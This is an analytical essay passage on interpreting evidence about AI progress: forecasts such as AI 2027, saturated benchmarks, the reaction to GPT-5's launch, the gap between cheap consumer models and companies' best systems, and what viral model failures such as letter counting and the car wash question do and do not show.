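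### Other forecasts and other yardsticks

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario with a bolder forecast. It predicted that by mid-2025 AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. In a reply to *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025), one of the scenario's authors said that "mid-2025" meant the end of August and agreed that GPT-5's release was worth watching.

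By that test, progress was slow. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), in which the scenario's authors assess their own forecasts, puts the starting score at 72% and the best score by the deadline at 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. That is a rise of 2.5 points, compared with the 13 they had expected. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reports higher scores, closer to the forecast, with 80% for Opus 4.1 in August and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. The scores probably differ because developers sometimes let a model make several attempts and submit the best one.

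A larger group of forecasters made the same mistake about this test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, whose median forecast for the best SWE-bench Verified score at the end of 2025 was 88%. The actual figure was 80.9%. All the models Epoch AI had run on the test had solved only 87% of the problems between them, so the median forecaster expected a single model to solve more than all of those models combined.

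The same forecasters were more accurate or too cautious on other benchmarks. They forecast 40% on FrontierMath, and the best model reached 40.7%. They forecast 60% on OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, and 62% on the cybersecurity test Cybench, but the actual results were 72.6% and 82%. They also expected unusually fast AI progress, and half of them thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. A year that met most of their forecasts would therefore have surprised many other people.

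The forecast can be as uncertain as the measurement. AI Futures Project found that time horizons had advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a central version of its model, but at 0.66 times the pace of its originally published curve, which contained an error. Someone who compared GPT-5 with the published graph would have seen a large shortfall, partly because the graph was wrong. Across all its numerical predictions, the group estimated that progress in 2025 was roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

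Epoch AI used GPT-5's own score to fix the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the index cannot be used to judge whether GPT-5 met anyone's July forecast. It does show a rate of progress of about 17 points a year, or one doubling of the time horizon every three and a half months, based on the 20-point gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 over about 14 months. But most of that period came before o3's release, so this rate is poor evidence about GPT-5's own contribution.

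### GPT-4 or last month's rival

Much of the argument over GPT-5 came from people comparing it with different models. The table shows the ratio of GPT-5's time horizon to those of some earlier models.

| Earlier model | Age when GPT-5 came out | GPT-5's multiple, first suite | GPT-5's multiple, January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 29 months | 26 | 61 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 months | 2.5 | 3.6 |
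| o3 | 4 months | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Grok 4 | 1 month | 1.3 | Not measured |

*No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete, argues that critics judged GPT-5 against competitors that were a few months old, but remembered GPT-4 as an improvement on much older technology. GPT-3 came out 34 months before GPT-4, and the public had seen few models in between. By August 2025, rival companies were releasing strong models almost every month, so each one was less likely to stand out even if the overall pace of progress had not changed.

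Showing that progress is slowing requires comparing rates over two periods. METR's time horizon estimates, as reported in Obsolete, are 9 seconds for GPT-3, 5 minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon doubled every 6.7 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and every 6.1 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so its growth did not slow. Obsolete sees a relative slowdown because it compares total growth, which was 33-fold over the first gap and 27-fold over the second, though it notes that the second gap was five months shorter.

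The right comparison also depends on what the observer already knew. Someone who had followed o1 and o3 had already taken most of the progress since GPT-4 into account, so citing the 26-fold gain as news in August would count old evidence twice. Someone who had last paid attention in 2023 had good reason to be impressed by the gain.

### How saturated tests hide gains

Alex Wilkins wrote in *New Scientist* that on many benchmarks GPT-5 had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. According to the article's headline, GPT-5's modest gains suggested a slowdown. When Obsolete asked which benchmarks he meant, Wilkins named two. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%, and GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a coding test, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%.

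A model that starts at 86% cannot gain another 42 points. On HumanEval, the error rate gives a better idea of the improvement. GPT-4 failed a third of the problems and GPT-5 failed 6.6%, so errors fell by a factor of five, compared with a factor of three from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This doesn't prove that the second advance was larger, because GPT-3 scored zero, which doesn't show how far below the test's level it was. The questions are also public, so a newer model may have been trained on some of them. But a shrinking gain in percentage points near the top of a test is almost as likely with fast progress as with slow, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

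GPT-5's gains over GPT-4 are larger on harder tests. According to *Obsolete*, GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, solved 2.8% of SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5 solved 65%. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 9.3% and OpenAI reports nearly 97% for GPT-5 Pro, the most expensive version. The second comparison favors GPT-5 because the Pro version uses far more computing power for each answer. Choosing only tests that GPT-4 failed also guarantees room for a large gain, so a fair comparison needs tests that are neither very easy nor very hard for either model.

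The article concedes to the critics that newer gains may matter less to users than earlier gains of the same size on a graph. GPT-3 could barely follow instructions, and the models after it crossed a threshold that made them useful to ordinary people. Fewer such thresholds remain, so a user could be right that GPT-5 felt like a smaller advance than GPT-4, even if both were on the same trend.

### The press and the critics

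The launch made a poor impression for reasons unrelated to the pace of AI progress. OpenAI showed charts whose bars did not match their numbers, the software that chose between models broke on the first day, and users protested when the company removed older models without warning. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* compares the reaction with the alarm over DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. He thinks publicity and timing made people overrate R1, and that similar factors, along with the name GPT-5, made them underrate OpenAI's model.

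*What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* summarises Cal Newport's *New Yorker* article on that question. Newport argues that companies turned to post-training once larger pre-training runs brought diminishing gains, and compares this to tuning a car instead of building a more powerful one. He thinks post-training raised scores on particular benchmarks without bringing the broad practical improvements people had come to expect.

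This explanation goes well beyond the evidence from GPT-5. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so its modest gains are not a direct test of larger pre-training runs. Newport's car analogy also leaves out the possibility that post-training can produce large and general gains, and o3's results on unfamiliar puzzles were some evidence that it can.

Marcus's *GPT-5 hot take*, published on launch day, was more measured than his reputation might suggest. He saw good progress on many fronts but thought GPT-5 was not clearly ahead of its competitors, and he noted that OpenAI had left out a comparison on ARC-AGI-2, where Grok 4 did better. According to Newport, he summed up his early impressions as "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming." Lambert also saw solid gains and no step change, but he compared GPT-5 with recent releases, while Marcus compared it with the huge leap that people had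 long expected.

The *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall. It quoted Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that people had expected to discover something totally new and hadn't really got it. It also quoted Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy, as saying it made sense for people to focus more on applications than on abstract ideas such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual work. It left out his next sentence, in which he said the technology was still advancing very rapidly.

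Brundage complained, and the paper restored the sentence. Obsolete calls the cut egregious and suspects that the reporters had decided on their story in advance. Mowshowitz also found the cut misleading but credits the paper for fixing it. Anyone who became more confident of a slowdown because the first version made a former OpenAI insider seem to accept one should have dropped that added confidence after reading the full quotation.

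### Washington

Talk of GPT-5's failure soon reached people who work on policy. Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, wrote that many people in Washington who barely used AI were asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed, although he did not think it had. His account is good evidence that the idea was spreading among people he knew, but it does not show how many officials believed it or whether any changed a decision.

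Two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, posted that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" and that AGI was overhyped. Obsolete notes that Trump decided shortly afterwards to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China, which are much weaker than Nvidia's best chips for training models but still very effective for running them. The timing does not show that GPT-5 influenced the decision, and the article offers no evidence from inside the government that it did.

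Mowshowitz, who thinks the decision was disastrous, argues against that explanation. Sacks had been making similar claims since he joined the administration, which had for months been pursuing a larger market share for American chips. If Sacks would have said much the same after almost any release, his post is little evidence that GPT-5 changed his mind. But Mowshowitz thinks the model gave people who already held this view a new talking point.

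The *Financial Times* described a stronger link, citing analysts who said Washington no longer considered AGI a risk and had turned its attention to spreading American chips and models. A think-tank researcher told the paper that the policy had probably changed because of a different belief about how likely a sudden takeoff was. That belief could have begun to change long before August, so even if the researcher is right, GPT-5 may not have caused the shift in belief.

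### The promises as forecasts

GPT-5's defenders compare it with trend lines, but OpenAI had not made its promises in those terms. According to Obsolete, Altman had said that the new model scared him and that using it was like having an adviser with a PhD in any subject. Newport compares GPT-5 with claims from other companies. Amodei had said that AI was starting to outperform people at almost all intellectual tasks and might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had said that superintelligence was in sight.

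The sceptics' best argument is that the industry's promises were forecasts too, made by people who had seen unreleased models and were spending enormous sums on them. An investor or official who believed them should have expected much more than 2.75 hours on METR's tasks, and so should have sharply lowered their expectations in August. It would be unfair to tell that person afterwards that only naive people had expected a leap. Lambert accepts part of this, since he blames the industry's unrealistic promises for the claims that GPT-5 was a flop.

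The name had also raised expectations. Wildeford says that each half-step in OpenAI's numbering had stood for roughly ten times more effective computing power, which suggested that GPT-5 would be a far larger model than GPT-4.5. He also passes on a rumour that OpenAI had considered using the name for o1 and o3, as it had with GPT-4.5, but decided that none of them was good enough. He assumes the company eventually gave up on a big leap and released something under pressure. If he is right, OpenAI had fallen short of its own hopes several times before August, and comparing GPT-5 with a forecast from July would not show this.

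Greenblatt had already lowered his forecast because of some of those earlier disappointments. Around the time OpenAI announced o3, he had put a fair amount of weight on unusually fast progress in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 then did less well than that view implied, and OpenAI released nothing much better than o3 at software engineering. So GPT-5 could come close to what he expected in July and still fall well short of what he had hoped for in December. In his July post, he worried that he had not updated enough on the year's results.

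An older forecast does not always make GPT-5 look worse, however. In March 2023, a forecast that started from GPT-4's time horizon of 5.4 minutes and assumed a doubling every seven months would have predicted about 95 minutes for August 2025. GPT-5's time horizon was 138 minutes. METR did not publish that trend until 2025, so this calculation is made in hindsight. Still, it shows that a model can fall short of what its makers promised and be ahead of a long-run trend.

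The sceptics can also accept every benchmark score but doubt that the scores measure useful work. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks in their own projects when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools were making them faster. In a smaller test, an AI agent wrote code that often passed all the automatic checks but very rarely passed human review. The programmers used tools from early 2025, before GPT-5, and METR calls the result a snapshot of one setting. The report also says that AI's ability to work autonomously may recently have advanced even faster than the long-term trend.

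Newport had asked whether the AI of August 2025 was about as good as it would get for a while. On software tasks of the kind METR uses, a better model came out less than four months after GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon 2.1 times as long as GPT-5's on the first suite and 1.5 times as long on the second.

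## Cheap consumer products as evidence about the best systems

Most people who tried GPT-5 in August 2025 did not use it at the setting used for its published scores. OpenAI ran its benchmarks at "high" reasoning effort, which *Introducing GPT-5* (OpenAI, 2025) describes as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. A free user with an everyday question usually got a quick answer from a model that did not reason at length. OpenAI also had an experimental system that was better at mathematics, which it had announced 19 days before releasing GPT-5. It did not plan to release anything as capable for months.

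A company can build a model at least as good as the one it sells, and perhaps a much better one. When a product has to serve hundreds of millions of people, the gap between the two depends largely on cost.

### How companies make answers cheap

A company pays to train a model once, but it pays for computing power every time someone asks a question. Suppose 500 million people each ask five questions a day, and a better answer costs one cent more. The extra cost would be $25 million a day, or about $9 billion a year, which is roughly what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI would spend in 2025 on all its computing power for research and development. For a hundred mathematicians asking the same number of questions each, the extra cost would be $5 a day.

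The simplest way for a company to save money is to use a smaller model, because the computing power needed for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in use. The company can also train a small model to imitate a larger one, which is called distillation. The small model keeps much of the larger one's ability and costs far less to run, and the public may never use the larger one.

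Companies also limit how long a model reasons. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, tested GPT-5 at four levels of reasoning effort on an index of eight benchmarks. It scored 68 at high effort, 67 at medium, 64 at low and 44 at minimal, and its token use varied by a factor of 23. At minimal effort it was about as good as GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, so a person who saw only those answers could reasonably have thought that nothing had improved. But most of the loss came between low and minimal effort, so a cheap product that reasons even a little may be much closer to the best version than people would expect from its price.

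GPT-5 used software called a router to choose between its fast model and its reasoning model. According to OpenAI, the choice depends on how complex the question is, whether answering it requires tools, and whether the user has asked for careful thought. OpenAI keeps training the router on data such as how often users switch models and which answers they prefer. At launch, free and paying users had access to the same main models but different usage limits, and anyone who reached a limit got a smaller "mini" version.

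The router makes personal impressions of GPT-5 hard to interpret. A poor answer to a hard question might mean that the reasoning model failed, or that the question never reached it. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduces, Altman said that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" on launch day because the router broke. He also promised to make it clearer which model was answering, which implies that early users often could not tell.

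Few people had been choosing reasoning models for themselves. According to Altman's figures, which Willison also quotes, the share of free users who used one on a given day rose from less than 1% before GPT-5 to 7% just after its launch. Among subscribers to Plus, a paid plan, it rose from 7% to 24%. These are daily shares, so the proportion who had ever tried a reasoning model could have been much higher. Still, on a typical day, more than 90% of free users did not use the main advance of the previous year, even just after the launch.

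OpenAI later reversed part of this change. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes a release note of 11 December 2025 announcing that free users and subscribers to Go, a cheap plan, would get GPT-5.2 Instant by default and would no longer be switched automatically to reasoning. The change affected hundreds of millions of people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which draws on reporting by WIRED. Some of them may have noticed worse answers to hard questions that month because of this product decision, even though the best models were still improving.

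### The olympiad model that OpenAI did not release

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. The model had the same time as the contestants, two sessions of four and a half hours, and no tools or internet access. It had to write proofs, which can run to several pages and are much harder to check than a numerical answer. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. Only 26 of the 630 contestants scored higher, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025).

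Three former olympiad medallists graded the proofs for OpenAI, which then published them. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) noted on the day of the announcement that nobody had independently confirmed the result.

*OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces posts by two of the researchers, Alexander Wei and Noam Brown. Wei wrote that GPT-5 was coming soon but that OpenAI did not plan to release anything this good at mathematics "for several months". Brown wrote that o1 had thought for seconds, while the Olympiad model thought for hours. Their colleague Sheryl Hsu later told Scientific American that GPT-5 did not include the new work. So anyone who judged OpenAI's mathematical ability by GPT-5 in August was ignoring better evidence that the company had already published.

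Google sold one version of a similar system and restricted access to a stronger one. *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025) explains that the model that reached the gold-medal standard took hours to work through complex problems, so Google gave it to a small group of mathematicians and academics. Subscribers to an expensive plan got a faster variation, which reached bronze level in Google's own tests. Epoch AI's independent assessment, *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, had to use the public version.

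Still, companies may not always have far better models in reserve. Brown said the olympiad result came from recently developed techniques and surprised even many researchers at OpenAI. The company had probably not been hiding this ability for long.

The result's implications outside mathematics were also unclear. In the discussion below *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025*, Greenblatt doubted that better performance on hard-to-check proofs would help much with software engineering, where checking the work is not the main obstacle. Another reader objected that AI is likely to get stuck on tasks with poor feedback, so progress on them matters a great deal. Greenblatt mostly withdrew his comment, though he still expected no noticeable jump when the new methods reached products.

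### The likelihood ratio of a mediocre free product

The forecaster who gives fast AI progress a 25% chance thinks a leading company's best system has an 80% chance of being excellent if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is not. She also thinks that if the company had an excellent system, there is an 85% chance it would still give free users a mediocre one because of costs. If its best system is mediocre, the free product must be mediocre too.

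The probability of a mediocre free product is 88% if progress is fast (0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 100%) and 97% if it is not (0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 100%).

| What she learns | Probability if progress is fast | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Her estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best system is excellent | 80% | 20% | 4 | 57% |
| Best system is mediocre | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 8% |
| Free product is excellent | 12% | 3% | 4 | 57% |
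| Free product is mediocre | 88% | 97% | 0.91 | 23% |

A mediocre free product lowers her estimate by only 2 points, while learning that the best system is mediocre would lower it by 17. But an excellent free product is as informative as seeing the best system, because the company must have an excellent system to give one away. Weighted by their probabilities, the possible rise and fall in her estimate still cancel out, since she gave an excellent free product only about a 5% chance.

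Her answer depends on how willing she thinks the company is to share its best work. If she thought it would give away an excellent system half the time, a mediocre free product would lower her estimate to 18%. OpenAI stopped sending free users' questions to a reasoning model, which suggests that the higher figure of 85% is closer to the truth, at least for that company.

In this example, if she already knows that the best system is excellent, she learns nothing about the pace of progress from the free product, because the chance of a mediocre free product is then 85% whether or not progress is fast. After 19 July 2025, she was nearly in this position for mathematics, but not for software engineering. OpenAI had announced no comparable result there, so GPT-5 at its higher settings was still useful evidence.

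### What a small model reveals about returns to size

A good objection to explaining GPT-5 only as a cheap product is that a company chooses which model to build, and its choice is evidence about what it has learned.

If GPT-5's training compute had grown as fast as that of earlier versions, pre-training alone would have taken about 10^27 arithmetic operations, according to Transformer. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop it, because the company's yearly spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* adds that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments. The smaller final run therefore does not show that OpenAI was making less effort.

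GPT-5 may show which kinds of training OpenAI thought were worth more effort. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt writes that GPT-5 probably isn't built on a substantially better pre-trained model. He calls this "some evidence" that OpenAI sees weak returns from further pre-training compared with reinforcement learning.

The cost of serving free users is only a partial answer to him. Epoch AI points out that if OpenAI had been worried about running costs, it could have trained a larger model and distilled it into a smaller one. OpenAI also sold GPT-5 Pro to customers willing to pay much more, and it used the extra computing power for longer reasoning, with several lines of thought in parallel. If a much larger model had been ready and clearly better, those customers would have been obvious buyers for it.

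A commenter on *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* offers another explanation. Many of the servers that run these models have limited memory, which may force a company to use fewer parameters than would be ideal for the compute it has. The company can then train the small model on far more data than usual. Because a small model may have had a lot of pre-training, its size alone is poor evidence that pre-training has stopped being worthwhile. Epoch AI's explanation, that OpenAI lacked the time to make its new training methods work on a larger model, also fits what happened.

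Suppose OpenAI had a 90% chance of building GPT-5 on a small model if it saw weak returns to size, and a 60% chance if it saw strong returns but faced these practical limits. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which would raise a 50% belief in weak returns to 60%. Someone who has already accounted for GPT-4.5 should change their estimate less, because OpenAI's experience with that model probably influenced its plans for GPT-5.

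Greenblatt's phrase "some evidence" is therefore about right, and it applies to pre-training, not to AI progress as a whole. When a reader suggested that OpenAI might have wanted the smallest model that could match its competitors, Greenblatt replied on Redwood Research's site that most of his change in view came from the year's results as a whole, not from GPT-5. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. If OpenAI returned to larger training runs, that would count against the idea that it had given up on larger models.

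### Cheaper siblings and restricted models in 2026

By 2026, OpenAI was selling models of different sizes under different names, which made the comparison easier. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the three GPT-5.6 models, each at its maximum reasoning effort.

| Model | Index score | Approximate cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | $1.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 55 | $0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | $0.21 |

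Artificial Analysis has changed its index since 2025, so these scores are not comparable with GPT-5's 68. Luna scored 8 points lower and cost about 80% less. A person who knew only Luna would have underestimated OpenAI's best public model, but by much less than someone who had used GPT-5 at minimal effort.

Price is also a poor guide to capability when the models come from different companies. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored one point more than Sol at about three times the cost. A cheaper model can do better on some kinds of work and worse on others. OpenAI reports that Terra and Luna both beat Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks in 55 fields, at around one-sixteenth of its cost, although both scored below it on the Artificial Analysis index.

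Access restrictions can also hide what the best systems can do. Anthropic limited who could use Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI keeps GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber features from ordinary users. If Astra refuses to break into a test network, that is almost no evidence that it can't. A weak result from GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper related model, would also be poor evidence about Astra's limits.

Part of the gap between consumer products and the best systems may come from the software around the model. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt expects that fairly simple improvements to this software could make a model significantly more useful on very large tasks than widely used public tools do. This was one reason he came to expect faster progress in 2026 than in 2025.

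Someone who sees only consumer products can learn something about how fast the best systems are improving by following those products for several years. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that frontier abilities would probably become widely available in less than a year. If that delay stays the same, cheap products will improve at the same rate as the best systems, only later. If companies hold back more of what their models can do, the delay will grow and progress will look slower than it is.

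### Questions that consumer products answer well

The free product is the right thing to test for some questions, such as whether AI helps ordinary people. GPT-5 brought reasoning to many free users who had never chosen to use it, and Wildeford called the release a small step for intelligence but "a giant leap for normal people". The removal of automatic reasoning in December 2025 was a real loss to free users, but it was almost no evidence about the best systems.

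Reliability is another such question. OpenAI reported that, with web search on, GPT-5's answers to typical ChatGPT questions were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. This is the company's own measurement, and it doesn't give the actual error rate, which a cautious user needs most. A 45% cut would reduce an error rate of 20% to 11%, which is still too high for many purposes. A teacher deciding whether pupils can rely on the free version would learn more from checking its answers to the questions pupils ask than from a gold medal that another model won after hours of reasoning.

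Falling prices are also evidence of progress. If a free model can do this year what only an expensive one could do last year, its maker has found a cheaper way to provide the same ability, even if the company's best system has barely improved. An employer choosing software for thousands of staff may care more about the lower price than about a new record set by the best system.

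## Widely shared failures of AI models

A model's wrong answer to an easy question can reach millions of people within a day, and it often comes from a free version. These mistakes are real, and some turn out to be common, but people see them because someone looked for one, or came across one and thought it was worth posting. This makes them filtered evidence, meaning evidence selected because it points one way. A developer's launch demonstration is filtered in the opposite direction, since the company selects successes.

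### The chance of at least one failure

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of questions, and people ask it n questions. The chance that it gets any one question right is 1 − p. If failures are independent, the chance that it gets all n right is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when GPT-5 came out. The table shows what to expect if each of them asks one question a week.

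| Failure rate | Expected failures per week | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.7 | 50% |
| One in a million | 700 | Practically 100% |
| One in ten thousand | 70,000 | Practically 100% |

A model that fails on one question in ten thousand fails a hundred times as often as one that fails on one in a million. But if both are widely used, each is practically certain to produce a failure that someone posts, so seeing one striking example barely helps distinguish them (the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1). Ten examples hardly help more, because either model produces far more failures than anyone will read about.

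An observer who is almost certain to see a viral failure within a week should barely lower her opinion of the model when she sees one, but should raise it sharply if the week passes without one. This is because the possible changes in her opinion, weighted by their probabilities, must cancel out.

Real failures are correlated. If a model miscounts the letters in a word, it may do so for everyone who asks. This correlation makes a week without failures more likely than the formula implies, but people who search for weak points and share tips make it less likely.

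A failure is much more informative when it comes from a small number of attempts. Suppose a woman tries 20 of her own questions on a new model. She has an 18% chance of finding at least one failure if the model fails 1% of the time, and an 88% chance if it fails 10% of the time. Finding a failure therefore gives her a likelihood ratio of nearly 5 in favour of the 10% rate. If she posts a screenshot, strangers should learn much less from it, because they would never have heard from her if all 20 answers had been right.

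### Letter counting

Language models receive text as tokens, so "strawberry" may arrive as "straw" and "berry" rather than as individual letters. In 2024, people noticed that leading models often miscounted the r's in that word. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) reported that GPT-4o miscounted the r's in 15.25% of 7,790 randomly chosen English words. This error rate is high for such a simple task, but someone who had seen only the widely shared failures might have expected worse.

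In *Blueberry Hill*, the sociologist Kieran Healy (2025) described asking GPT-5, on the day OpenAI launched it, how many times the letter b appears in "blueberry". It answered three and kept defending that answer when he objected. The router's failure that day could explain the mistake.

The blogger minimaxir (2025) sent the question to a range of models through an API, 274 times each. Most models answered correctly every time. But GPT-5 Chat was wrong so often that he suspected an error in his own setup, until he got similarly poor results from OpenAI's API directly. The broken router therefore can't be the whole explanation.

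He also asked each model about "strawberry" 100 times, and all of them scored perfectly except Gemini 2.5 Flash. He suspects that developers added this famous question to their training data. If so, GPT-5 Chat's perfect score on "strawberry" was poor evidence that it could count letters.

Later models have the same problem. According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), the leading models of November 2025 answered the strawberry question correctly when asked directly, but could still fail on slight variations, such as an extra r in the word. These examples came from a few deliberate attempts to fool the models, so they do not show how often the models fail. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports accuracy for several small, openly available models, which scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Some of them nearly always gave the same answer,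 usually "one". However, models this small are a poor guide to frontier models.

### Mislabelled maps

Many people also mocked GPT-5's maps. Sherwood News reported that when a user asked GPT-5 for the US states with an R in their names, it included Indiana and Illinois, then offered to draw a map of its answer. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Is Still a Bullshit Machine* described badly labelled maps of the United States and Australia. Gizmodo's own testing ended when it reached the free plan's limit.

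Nobody appears to have published a failure rate for these maps. The closest thing to a retest is *Chain of thought hallucination?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log in which the author asked GPT-5 for a labelled timeline of American presidents. An early version included "Edward Weirdl", the next included "Trumpp Joe", and the author gave up after the eighth. The attempts were not independent samples, because they came from one conversation, but they make it unlikely that the errors were due to a single unlucky image.

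GPT-5 may have had trouble drawing the labels, since its own text output described names in the timeline as incorrect and fictional. In a comment on Language Log's *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* (2025), the linguist Mark Liberman suggested that a better test would be to ask a model to label an existing image. That would test a model's knowledge of a map separately from its ability to draw one. Without a failure rate for GPT-5, one correct map from a later model would not show how much had changed.

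### The car wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, even though he would need the car at the car wash to wash it.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Felix Wunderlich (2026) asked each model the car wash question once, and 11 correctly said to drive. When he asked each model ten more times, only five were right every time and 33 were never right. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 10 out of 10 and GPT-5 scored 7, but the newer GPT-5.2 scored 0. Wunderlich's company, Opper, sells tools for improving models' answers, so it had an interest in finding unreliable answers. But it also had 10,000 people answer the question, and only 71.5% chose to drive.

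How often a model fails the question depends heavily on the rest of the prompt. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the question 20 times, with the distance set to 100 metres, and it was wrong every time. With instructions to state the situation, task, action and result in order, it was right 17 times out of 20. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested the same approach on its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With those instructions alone, the model was right 100 times out of 100. When they were part of a longer prompt from a working product, it was right between 0% and 30% of the time.

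Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested whether the mistake extended to similar questions. They gave 14 models 142 everyday questions, each with an unstated condition that ruled out the obvious answer. The models were right 84% of the time overall, but only 61.5% of the time when the condition was that an object had to be at the destination. In a second set of questions, which people had checked more carefully, GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time on questions of this type. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models said to drive only 46% of the time on average. These results are from models available in July 2026, so newer models had not fixed the problem.

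### What a failed prompt can prove

In July 2020, soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, the writer Gwern (2020) wrote, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." A model that correctly explains how to solve a difficult problem must have the necessary knowledge in some form, but a model that fails may have been given an unclear prompt or settings that made its answers too random.

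Gwern compares this to an IQ test, which a child can easily fail on purpose but can hardly ace by accident. He also gives the example of Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who had collected GPT-3's failures. They had filtered their questions through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on a modified version of GPT-3. When another researcher put the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them.

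Jo's experiment supports Gwern's point, because the instructions that raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0 to 17 out of 20 contained no new facts about cars. The model also corrected itself 95% of the time when Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, but that result is less impressive because the question hints at the answer.

A right answer proves knowledge only if luck and bad reasoning are unlikely to have produced it. A coin toss between walking and driving would be right half the time. In Wunderlich's first round, Perplexity's Sonar model correctly said to drive, but its reason was that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking causes more pollution than driving. It answered incorrectly in all ten later tries.

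Enough failures are good evidence that a model lacks an ability, though they can't prove it. Suppose each well-designed prompt has a 30% chance of bringing out an ability the model has. If the prompts are independent, a model with the ability would fail ten in a row about 3% of the time (0.7^10). Ten failures would therefore lower the odds that the model has the ability by a factor of about 35, compared with about 1.4 for a single failure.

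### The critics' case

One counterexample refutes a claim that a model never makes a certain kind of mistake. Altman compared GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert, and minimaxir thinks it is silly to say this of a model that can't count the letters in a word. Altman's claim was too vague for one error to refute, since experts make silly mistakes too, but a fault that recurs over hundreds of trials is harder to excuse.

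Critics can also reply that users need reliability more than knowledge that a model shows only with the right prompt. Healy was unimpressed by suggestions that he should rewrite his question until GPT-5 got it right. Someone who doesn't already know the answer can't tell when to stop rewriting.

A model with a perfect test score can still fail many times in wide use. A model that fails 3% of the time has a roughly 5% chance (0.97^100) of passing 100 trials in a row, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's 100 correct answers don't rule out a failure rate of about 3%. At that rate, it would get 21 million out of 700 million questions wrong.

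Critics also argue that a trivial error may be a sign of a general weakness. Marcus wrote in 2022 that the general phenomenon's reproducibility matters, regardless of what happens to a particular prompt. Later evidence supports him on the car wash question. *BrainBench* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 40% on questions with similar physical constraints. It attributes the errors to models failing to use knowledge they have, which is consistent with both Gwern's view that they have the knowledge and Marcus's view that the weakness is general.

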